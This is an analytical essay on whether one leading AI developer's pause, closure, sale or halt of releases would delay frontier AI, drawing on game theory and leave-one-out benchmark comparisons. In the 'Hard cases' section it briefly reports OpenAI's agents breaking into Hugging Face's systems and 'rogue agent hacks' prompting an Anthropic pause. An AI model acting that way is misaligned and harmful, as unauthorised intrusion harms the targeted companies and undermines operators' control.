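# How much one leading developer's withdrawal would delay frontier AI

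## The claim that another lab would take its place

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they release stronger ones every few months. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. Researchers, executives and critics of the industry have argued for years about whether one of these companies could slow progress by stopping. A common answer is that it could not, because a competitor would soon do the same work. That answer is a claim about replaceability, which is the degree to which others would do what a departing developer would have done, and how soon. Delay is how much later a given capability arrives than it would have if the company had kept working, and it is short when replaceability is high.

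### Frontier developers and what they need

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, code and images and adjust the weights step by step until the model predicts the material well. Developers then train it further on human feedback and on tasks whose answers a machine can check. Most of the strongest models are closed, which means customers use them over the internet without access to the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A developer that withdraws can therefore switch off its closed models, but it can't take back open weights that people have already downloaded.

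Two American companies led the field in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged from revenues and scores on standard benchmarks that the others would find it hard to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, put Anthropic first, mostly on commercial grounds. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI, also compete at or near the frontier. Meta and Microsoft train large models of their own, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba and others in China, often with open weights. The group has no clear boundary. For example, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much younger firm, is among the 1,171 "employees of frontier AI companies" who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement on the speed of AI development.

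Staying in this group takes compute, researchers, data and money. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. In its scenarios for American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient". Most of the money is also spent on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future. xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

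The researchers' contribution is changing. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. One of their tests shows the human edge in that choice. They took 127 moments at which a researcher's next move had already been a strong one and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, acting as judge, preferred the models' suggestion only about 20% of the time. Labs now use their latest model to help build the next one, so a rival with a weaker model has a weaker assistant, and a lead could to that extent reinforce itself.

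### The argument in four premises

People who hold that a withdrawal would change little seldom write the argument out in full. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. **Rivals are close behind.** The nearest competitor reaches each level of capability soon after the leader, within weeks or months on the usual telling.
2. **They can learn what the leader knows.** Knowledge spreads through papers, products, departing staff and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this last channel seriously enough to want measures against unauthorised distillation by Chinese developers, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.
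3. **The leader's staff and compute pass to them.** Researchers take jobs at other labs, data centres find new tenants, and customers and investors follow.
4. **They will not slow down.** Rivals keep their pace, or raise it, when the leader stops.

So, the argument concludes, the frontier hardly moves.

How far the conclusion follows depends on what "hardly" means. If the closest rival is three months behind the leader, both advance at the same speed, and the leader stops today, then the frontier stands still for three months while the rival catches up, and every later level arrives three months late. So even with rivals close behind and undeterred, the delay is about as long as the lead. It is shorter only if the rival speeds up, either by copying what the leader has already worked out (the second premise) or by gaining the leader's people and chips (the third).

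If a rival keeps up partly by learning from the leader, the leader's withdrawal could also slow the rival. The rival could copy the leader's last model for a while, but would then have to make advances on its own. A short lag while both firms are developing models therefore does not establish how fast the rival would progress alone.

Anthropic's essay lends the third premise some support, though Favaro and Clark wrote it to make a different point. They say that ideas that change the whole approach arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They call large-scale research progress "mostly a function of tools and resources". If that is right, a well-funded rival that takes over the leader's chips gains most of what made the leader fast. If progress is instead limited by the judgement of a few hundred people about which experiments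 to run, the delay depends largely on where those people go and whether they keep working together.

No single body of evidence settles all this, because each kind bears on a different step.

| Kind of evidence | Premise it tests | What would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Dated benchmark results and model releases | Rivals are close behind | A lead of many months, or one that widens on the hardest tasks or in unreleased models |
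| Cases of distillation, copied methods and staff moves | They can learn what the leader knows | Rivals that stall once the leader stops publishing or guards its models better |
| What became of people when labs split, stalled or closed | Staff pass to them | Researchers who leave the field, or who achieve less once scattered |
| Studies of whether chips or ideas limit progress | Compute passes to them and is enough | Rivals with ample chips that still fall behind |
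| Rivals' conduct and spending during past pauses | They will not slow down | Rivals that pause too, or cut their budgets |
| Histories of invention, including near-simultaneous discoveries | The conclusion as a whole | Advances that waited years for one firm or one person |

### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described, without endorsing it, some scientists' view that a feasible technology "will be developed regardless" of one policymaker's scruples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied this view to particular labs, writing that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would build the fatal system perhaps a year later. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes both men and disputes the conclusion that people draw from such remarks.

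In 2026 the leading companies themselves made the claim, in wordings that differ in important ways. Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that they find missing, and that it "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. They were fairly careful, comparing who would lead and what political process would follow without estimating how far any date would move. They added that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up, which assumes that someone is close enough to do so.

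Felstead (2026) writes more bluntly in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that a single lab that paused "would accomplish little". He cites Anthropic's essay for this claim, so the two sources are not independent evidence for it. His own argument concerns Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, under which courts ordinarily condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without weighing the reasons for them. A formal pact to pause might fall under that rule. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement with competitors, so its lawyers can approve that more easily than a joint pause.

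Amodei's own position is less clear. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads a January 2026 essay by Amodei as saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, does call for slower progress. In it he committed Anthropic unilaterally to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and then among governments. He wrote that abstaining altogether would deny people the benefits of AI or simply place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The replacement he has in mind is a state such as China, and the lag there would be longer than the one between Anthropic and OpenAI. By November he was firmer, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

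Others speak mainly about competitive pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does. Musk expected research to continue at its present speed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, though he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Publicly available AI would then stall while the labs' unreleased systems kept advancing. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the broadest claim, that a company that paused alone might forfeit its position among the leaders and years of effort, and still leave the world "no safer".

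Nearly all of this testimony bears on the fourth premise. The speakers know the pressure first-hand and explain why a company that fears its rivals does not stop, but they say almost nothing about how quickly a rival could replace the leader's work. They also have a stake, since believing that stopping is pointless gives a company an excuse to continue. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for an industry-wide plan. The claim may still be true, but the fact that many executives repeat it is little evidence for it.

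### Replies

Grace wrote her reply in December 2022, before most of the current spending, for people who feared AI but dismissed any attempt to slow it. She suspects that people treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and so conclude that if nobody can stall AI forever, nobody can stall it at all. Real quantities are finite, so one can try to estimate the length of a delay.

Her evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people left alone or held back. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone in any country pursues human cloning, even without a treaty among all countries. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial disease killed about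 300,000 Americans a year. The first two cases are unlike one firm leaving a crowded race, because regulation or a shared aversion restrained nearly everyone at once. Penicillin is a closer comparison, because an obviously valuable drug went undeveloped for eleven years, but Fleming had no rival a few months behind him with a laboratory built to develop it.

Grace also questions whether the labs are in an arms race of the kind that makes stopping futile. She sets up a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit. If only one player builds, it takes the other's ten units, but any building at all carries a chance of destroying everything that both players have. With that chance at 50%, the expected payoffs to one firm are these:

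| | Rival builds | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Firm stops** | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best move here is to copy its rival, so if one stops, the other has a reason to stop too. But the best move depends on the probability of disaster, *p*. If the rival has stopped, building yields 9 − 20*p* and stopping yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and stopping yields −10. A player therefore builds whatever the rival does when *p* is below 0.45, copies the rival when *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, and never builds when *p* is above 0.9. The fourth premise holds without conditions only when *p* is below 0.45.

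Grace says she made up the numbers, and a loss as large as human extinction would lower the thresholds. Still, the game shows that whether rivals keep building depends on how dangerous they believe AI is, and they may not think it dangerous enough to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. A firm that used a figure near ten per cent in Grace's game would build regardless.

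Her players are also equals, unlike a leader and its pursuer. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which the gap between the players is one of four parameters. In one possible outcome, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. The leader's withdrawal would then delay frontier AI by less than the length of its lead.

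A second reply is that the leader's presence speeds up the other firms. Amodei concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, a forecast that assumes the remaining firms would keep the same speed after the leader withdrew leaves out part of the effect. Amodei also reports that when recruits told the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon took an interest in it. Rivals that watch Anthropic's safety practices presumably watch its product launches too.

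If Anthropic's entry sped up its rivals, its withdrawal would not necessarily slow them down again. Data centres that a rival ordered to keep up with Anthropic would remain, as would the contracts and investor expectations behind them. The withdrawal might ease the pressure only on the next round of spending, in which case it would slow rivals late, if at all.

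## What counts as withdrawal and what counts as delay

A leading developer can withdraw by pausing, closing, selling itself or no longer releasing models. Rivals would keep their own data centres in every case. What happens to the leader's data centres and staff depends on how it withdraws, and rivals gain something different in each case.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

A company that pauses stops training more capable models but keeps its people and chips. Its rivals gain only time, and they lose the chance to learn from its next model. The economist Gan (2026) distinguishes two kinds of pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the first, the company uses all its chips to serve customers, so it has more capacity to sell and may take business from its rivals. In the second, it moves its research chips to safety work and keeps the same share for customers.

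The length of the pause also matters. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes "burning a lead," where a company is far enough ahead to slow down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race," where it slows or stops even though others will pass it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. A company that burns a lead can slow down only for as long as the lead lasts. One that drops out can still do safety research for everyone's benefit, but the remaining labs go on building the systems it was worried about.

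If a leading developer closes, rivals can hire its researchers, rent its data centres and sign up its customers. But they also lose a source of models to study and copy, and a competitor that made them hurry. The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* recommends closure mainly for the alarm it would raise among governments and other labs. A reader objected that only OpenAI or Anthropic could have this effect, because if any other company closed, most people would see its stated reason as an excuse for losing money. If governments did respond, the delay would come from their restraints on rivals, not from the loss of the leader's own work. The essay also proposes an alternative, in which the company spends its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money runs out. Rivals would not get its staff and chips until then.

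A company can also stop releasing models but keep building them, which takes it off the public frontier but is not, strictly speaking, a withdrawal from development. Rivals then have the market for new models to themselves, but they can't test, imitate or distil the unreleased ones. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by the research group AI Impacts, labs keep learning how to build stronger models without releasing them if the learning comes from training rather than deployment. The leader could also use its unreleased models in its own research, so its lead might grow unseen until lost revenue limited its spending.

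In a sale or merger, the buyer gets the leader's staff, chips and customers together, as well as the weights and unpublished methods that no other lab might get after a closure. If the buyer is the closest rival, it reaches the leader's level on the day it receives the weights. The other labs gain only the people who leave, and they face a larger competitor. If a buyer from outside the industry keeps the team at work, the pace of development may not change. A sale therefore counts as a withdrawal only if the buyer ends or suspends the leader's programme.

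### Three measures of delay

The most direct measure is the date when a given level of capability arrives. The delay can differ from level to level, and a rival could overtake at any of them, so Gan's limit on delay applies to every level and not just the last. Another measure is the rate effect, a lasting change in the speed of progress. Both measures can differ between the public frontier and the internal one, which includes models that labs have built but not released.

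Some invented numbers show how far the measures can diverge. Suppose that lab A scores 100 on an index of capability and lab B scores 94. Both gain two points a month, so B is three months behind, and each releases a model two months after finishing it. If nothing happens, A reaches 102 in month 1 and 124 in month 12, and releases its 124-point model in month 14. Three events would change this as follows:

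| Event | Delay of level 102, internal | Delay of level 124, internal | Lasting change in rate | Delay of level 124, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closes and B carries on as before | 3 months | 3 months | None | 3 months |
| B buys A and then, with no close competitor, gains only 1.5 points a month | 10 days | 4 months | −25% | 4 months |
| A stops releasing models but goes on training them | None | None | None | 3 months |

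The delay would grow for as long as the slower rate lasted, from ten days for the first new model after the merger to eight months for level 148.

Delay from slower research need not build up this fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab uses half its compute for capability research and the period lasts 18 months. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so halving that share makes research about 29% slower at any given date and capability. With a fixed stock of chips, the period would grow to about 25 months. In the model it grows to only 22.1 months, because compute doubles every six months and the slower lab has more chips when it reaches each later stage. The 18-month figure comes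 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present it as a measurement, but the mechanism is relevant wherever compute keeps growing.

The public and internal frontiers visibly diverged in the summer of 2026. By 7 August, OpenAI had determined that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official on the company's plans to delay the release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still described general availability as coming "soon". Dating capabilities by release would therefore place Astra's at least three and a half weeks too late.

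### A maximum, not a sum

If a steelmaker with 30% of the market closes, the world's output of new steel initially falls by 30%. The AI frontier, however, is the level of the best lab, not the sum of what all labs produce. Suppose labs A, B and C are at 100, 94 and 84 points. If B or C closes, A is still at 100 and advancing, but if A closes, the best remaining lab is at 94.

Removing a lab delays the frontier only if the lab was ahead, if others learned from it, or if it pushed them to go faster. The leave-one-out frontier, the record of best models recomputed without one developer's models, shows only whether the lab was ahead. That result depends on which skills the index covers, since a lab that trails on average may lead in coding or biology, and closing it would then delay progress there.

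Other labs can learn a great deal from one lab's research. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google, according to an article in Lawfare. A count of which lab had the best model in later years would leave out Google's contribution.

If every lab published all its findings immediately, progress at the frontier would depend much more on the labs' combined research and less on the leader's alone. Each lab's research would advance a frontier they all shared, so losing any lab would remove part of the effort, whether or not it was in the lead. Gan analyses this case in his paper on racing labs. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, so they fall somewhere between this case and complete secrecy.

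It is harder to tell whether the change in competitive pressure after a withdrawal would slow the remaining labs or speed them up. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the industry's total danger at a given research effort does not rise with the number of labs. Losing a trailing lab would then slow the leader a little. But if each additional lab adds its own danger, labs may hold back more as their number grows, and a departure could speed up the rest.

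### What happens when a paused lab resumes

How much a pause delays a lab depends on how fast the lab moves afterwards. AI Impacts describes two simplified models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a lab quickly returns to that curve after resuming. In the other, the lab resumes at its old rate, so its capabilities are delayed by the length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't estimate where.

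Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B and pauses for two months. If A resumes at its old rate, its lead shrinks to one month and every later capability level arrives two months late. If A makes up the lost time, the next level is late, but later ones arrive on schedule and A regains its three-month lead. If the pause is long enough, B passes A. The frontier's delay, if A resumes at its old rate, is then the shorter of A's pause and the time B takes to catch up, which can exceed three months if B had been copying A. If A makes up the lost time, it could retake the lead and cancel part of that delay.

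Gan's work on risk ceilings gives one reason why a lab could recover part of the time lost to a pause. In his scenario, the lab's compute quadruples during a year's pause, so an eighth of its chips can then do the research that half of them did before. If the lab puts half its chips back on research, it moves faster than it would have without the pause. By his equations, a twelve-month pause at the start delays the next level by twelve months, the halfway point by about six and the end point by only about five.

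This assumes that the paused lab keeps buying chips, and that chips can make up for missed experience. To test the second assumption, AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a model would have been if someone had done an equally large training run in 2018. The weaker the 2018 model would have been, the more the methods found in between mattered. If it would have been nearly equal, then scale accounted for most of the improvement, and a lab could return quickly to the curve once it had the chips. A related test is whether a lab could carry out a run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations at short notice without wasting much of the compute.

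The post gives reasons to doubt a full recovery. A run of that size would go better if the lab had done one a tenth as large a year earlier. A paused lab also forgoes the revenue, investors, recruits and better research tools that stronger models bring. But a lab that pauses alone can learn from the rivals that carried on, which it couldn't do if the whole industry had stopped.

The spring-back model has little historical support. AI Impacts' follow-up post, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause and faster growth afterwards. The only example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines developed for aircraft. Records then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite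 to the old trend. Optical cables did return to their trend after a pause, but that pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once.

The post concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. Its reasons apply better to an industry-wide ban than to one company's pause. A ban would drive away investors and students and reduce demand for better chips, but if only one lab stopped, its rivals would sustain that demand. Some spring-back is therefore more plausible for a single lab than the historical search suggests, provided the lab can still pay for its chips.

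### Hard cases

OpenAI's 2026 pause shows how difficult it is to measure the delay a real pause causes. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued. The delay may therefore have been shorter than two weeks, or longer, since the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted only on the 28th. Anthropic also disclosed a partial pause lasting several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, so OpenAI's effect on the frontier is even harder to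 isolate.

The episode may also have reduced the rate of research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If that overhead applied to all of a lab's research compute, and research speed scaled with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, research would be about 9% slower. The true figure should be well below this because the monitoring covers only part of the work. But the slowdown would last, whereas a lab might make up the lost fortnight.

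If the lab in second place closes, the frontier isn't delayed at first, and it may advance faster if the leader hires the lab's staff and takes over its chips. The closure matters more if the leader later withdraws too. With A at 100, B at 94 and C at 84, A's exit delays the frontier by three months if B is still operating and by eight months if B has already closed, assuming that C has kept its pace and gained nothing from B.

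A lab that stops publishing but keeps selling access has not withdrawn and is no less advanced, but its followers have less to learn from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower's speed as its own research plus a fixed share of its gap to the leader, so the gap stabilises when the follower's total speed equals the leader's. Suppose that each month B gains half a point from its own research and closes a quarter of its six-point gap by copying, which together match A's two points a month. If A's secrecy halves the share B can copy, the gap grows towards twelve points, or six months of progress at A's speed. The frontier is not delayed, but A becomes harder to replace. The effect is limited because B can still study and distil A's products.

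Secrecy might even speed up frontier AI development. In Gan's model of racing labs, full and immediate publication lengthens the 18-month period to the 69 months the labs would choose under a common rule, because no lab can get ahead by hurrying. If one lab stopped publishing in that situation, it would have a reason to race again, and then so would its rivals.

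## How far behind the closest rival is

Labs release their models on known dates and outsiders test them, so the gap between a leader and its closest rival is easier to measure than the other quantities in the argument. The comparison needs a scale that stays useful for years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. Epoch therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

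### How the index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Every model has a capability, C. Every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how sharply it separates models near its own level. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

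A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one.

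Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark saturates. The calculation uses only benchmark results, not who made a model or when, so it does not bias the scores towards a smooth trend or a close race.

Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. At the faster rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

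### The record without OpenAI

Epoch's table of 1 September 2026 gives scores and release dates for more than 150 models. To see how much later each level would have arrived without OpenAI, one can remove OpenAI's models and find the first remaining model that equals or beats each OpenAI record. The record-setters alone would give a rough estimate, but the full list is better because a model that never set a record might still be the first to match one of OpenAI's.

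| OpenAI's record | ECI | Release | First other model at that level | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 14 Mar 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 9 Apr 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 13 May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 17 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 16 Apr 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
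| o3-pro | 147.5 | 10 Jun 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 7 Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 5 Mar 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 23 Apr 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

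The median of the thirteen waits is 103 days, but the waits are not independent observations, because only eight rival releases end them. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, ends four. Those four waits fall from 216 days to 42 because each starts at a later OpenAI release and ends on the same day, so the decline isn't evidence that Google was catching up faster.

GPT-4's lead of almost a year is by far the longest, and it doesn't depend on a small difference in scores. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points lower than the March version, and no other company matched even that lower score before Claude 3 Opus. The index includes no models from before 2023, so estimating how long rivals took to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, requires other evidence.

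The waits in the table are also longer than the typical delay, because each record is the top of a jump. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini raised the frontier from 130 to 136.6 in one day. Google had a model at 132.7 twelve days later, but no other developer reached 136.6 for 130 days. The delay without OpenAI averages 52 days across every level between the scores of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, the best model in the table. This average is the better figure for progress in general, but the longer waits matter to anyone worried about a particular skill that only the newest model has.

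### The record without Google or Anthropic

Google's models set only two records in this period, and OpenAI soon beat both. Without Google, models would have reached Gemini 2.5 Pro's level 22 days later, with o3, and Gemini 3 Pro's level 23 days later, with GPT-5.2. The average delay over all levels is about three days. These estimates count only Google's released models, not its research, such as the transformer.

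Anthropic's first two records made somewhat more difference. Claude 3 Opus led for 40 days before GPT-4 Turbo passed it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days before OpenAI's first reasoning models did. Its third record, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5. By 1 September, 84 days later, no other company had matched it, and OpenAI had still not made Astra generally available. Even so, the average delay without Anthropic up to that date is only about five days, because Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, which is three weeks of progress at the usual pace.

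The past record therefore makes OpenAI look hard to replace and Anthropic easy to replace, but the labs' positions had changed by the end of 2026. A chart by the data-visualisation group Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, at 174. Epoch's trend line, extended to late November, gives about 168.5, with a 90% range from 165 to 175. After the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI second on its Intelligence Index, a separate measure.

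If OpenAI was on that trend line, Anthropic's lead would be four to five months, far more than in September. But this comparison is shaky because Epoch recalculates the whole index as results come in. Globaia's chart puts GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the September table, so the newest scores may not be on quite the same scale as the trend line.

### How long a model or a company leads

The top model changes more often than the leading company does, so frequent changes of model don't show that a leading developer is easy to replace. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to June 2026, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but some of those changes were between models from the same company.

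In the September table, too, 17 models take first place after GPT-4, but the lead passes from one company to another only nine times. In the other eight cases, a new OpenAI model overtook an older one. From December 2025 to June 2026, for instance, OpenAI led for 180 days, though none of its four record-setting models led for more than eight weeks. The median unbroken lead by a company is twelve weeks, excluding Anthropic's ongoing one. OpenAI was ahead for about four-fifths of the time between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026.

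A company can lead for a long time by a very small margin, so time at the top doesn't measure the delay from a withdrawal either. OpenAI led for 216 days from April 2025, but 84 days into that lead, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3. If OpenAI had stopped after releasing o3, other companies would still have nearly matched that model by July.

### A lead in a single skill

An overall score can hide a lead in one field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in results published in May. On this exercise, the second company was about a month behind.

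The dates show when the tests and reports came out, so either model may have had the skill earlier. One exercise also doesn't measure cyber capability as a whole. But Epoch lists an early version of Mythos Preview without an ECI score, so a leave-one-out calculation based on the index would miss this lead.

### If several labs stopped

If both OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew, the delay would be about half a year at recent capability levels, much longer than if only one did, because each is currently the other's main replacement. In the September table, the first model from any other company to reach the level of GPT-5.3 Codex is Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, after 161 days. No company other than OpenAI and Anthropic had reached GPT-5.4 Pro's level by the end of the table, after 180 days.

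Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was slightly ahead of Google's best model. Open weights are the last fallback because a developer that withdraws can't take them back. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January 2026 onwards and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points. Epoch's October 2025 study had found a lag of three months.

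These two averages do not fit together well, since 8 points would take almost seven months at the usual pace of 14 points a year. The September table gives a similar spread for individual models. Kimi K2.6 trailed the first closed model to reach its level by five months, GLM-5.2 by seven, and Kimi K3 by about four and a half. Four to seven months is therefore a safer estimate than four.

Open-weight models may also be further behind than their scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate its abilities, and mentions some evidence of this for open-weight models. It also tries to limit the effect of developers publishing only their best results by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

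### How reliable the dates are

Small changes in the scores can move a wait by months. Epoch's study of how long models stay on top used an earlier calculation of the index, from the summer of 2026. Repeating the exercise with those scores gives quite different waits for some of OpenAI's records:

| Level first reached by | Wait with the earlier scores | Wait with the September scores |
|---|---|---|
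| o3 | 84 days | 216 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 56 days | 126 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 70 days | 112 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84 days | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Not yet reached | 47 days |

Grok 4 was level with o3 in the earlier scores but a fraction of a point behind in the September ones, so by the September scores no rival matched o3 until Gemini 3 Pro came out. Differences this small mean little, since the September table gives GPT-5.5 Pro a 90% interval of about three points either way, which corresponds to eleven weeks of progress. The median wait is steadier than the individual waits. It is 84 days with the earlier scores and 103 days with the September ones, so about three months is a reasonable estimate from either set.

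Missing scores cause a more predictable error, because leaving out a rival can only make a wait look longer. Counting only models that set a record would raise the wait for o1-mini's level from 130 days to 194, because it would exclude DeepSeek-R1, which never led the index. Even the full list lacks ECI scores from Epoch for Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, both from the summer of 2025. Either might have reached GPT-5's level before Gemini 3 Pro did. If the scores are right, the 103-day wait for GPT-5's level is therefore a maximum, as are most of the other waits.

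Release dates can make a rival's lag look shorter or longer than it is. Labs finish models before they release them, so the time between two releases equals the lag in capability only if both companies hold their models back for the same time. Epoch lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If OpenAI didn't improve o3 in those months, and Google finished Gemini 3 Pro a month before releasing it, the real lag would be about ten months, compared with seven by release date. If the rival holds its models back for longer than the leader does, the real lag is shorter than the time between releases.

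When two models score near the top of most available tests, their scores could understate the gap between them until someone writes harder tests. Epoch keeps adding benchmarks for this reason, and the new results can change the estimated gap between models released months earlier.

The calculation also assumes that rivals would have released the same models on the same days without the leader. That is doubtful, because companies watch each other's launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026, though this may have been a coincidence. If a rival hurried a launch to answer the leader, or learned from the leader's models, it would have released its model later without the leader, and the measured lag would understate its catch-up time.

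## How rivals learn what the leader knows

A rival that reaches the leader's level three months later may have worked out the methods itself or taken many of them from the leader. Release dates don't show which happened, but a rival that relies on the leader for ideas would lose that source if the leader stopped.

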